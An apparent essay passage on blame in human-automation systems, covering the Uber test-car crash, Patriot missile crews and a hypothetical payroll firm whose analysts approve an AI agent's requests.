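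The case fits the idea better if control includes the conditions of the work. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called such distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Laboratory researchers had long warned of this problem. Uber nevertheless gave the job to one person, seldom checked how she was doing it and disabled the braking system that might have compensated for a lapse. The criminal case dealt only with her responsibility for looking away, but the company was also responsible for making her attention the main defence.

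The prosecution may have discouraged other test drivers from using their phones, but it could do much less to stop drivers' minds from wandering while they watched the road. It also gave companies little reason to bring back a second operator. The NTSB, by contrast, called for plans to manage inattention before testing begins.

The Patriot crews fit Elish's description more closely. They had about a minute to decide, their screen identified the aircraft as a missile, and their training encouraged them to believe it. Yet Hawley warned against blaming them too much, and traced their errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. So an institution can look for causes beyond the person at the controls, even when that person made the final decision.

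The payroll company could prepare for the same question by asking whether another careful analyst, given the same screen and time, would have made the same mistake. If it plants false alarms to test its approvals, it will already have some evidence. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, and disciplining one of them would not have made the next more likely to refuse it. If most of its analysts approve the same mistaken disconnection, the company should change the request, the time limit or the agent's authority. An analyst is more to blame for approving the request without opening it when colleagues had read it and refused.
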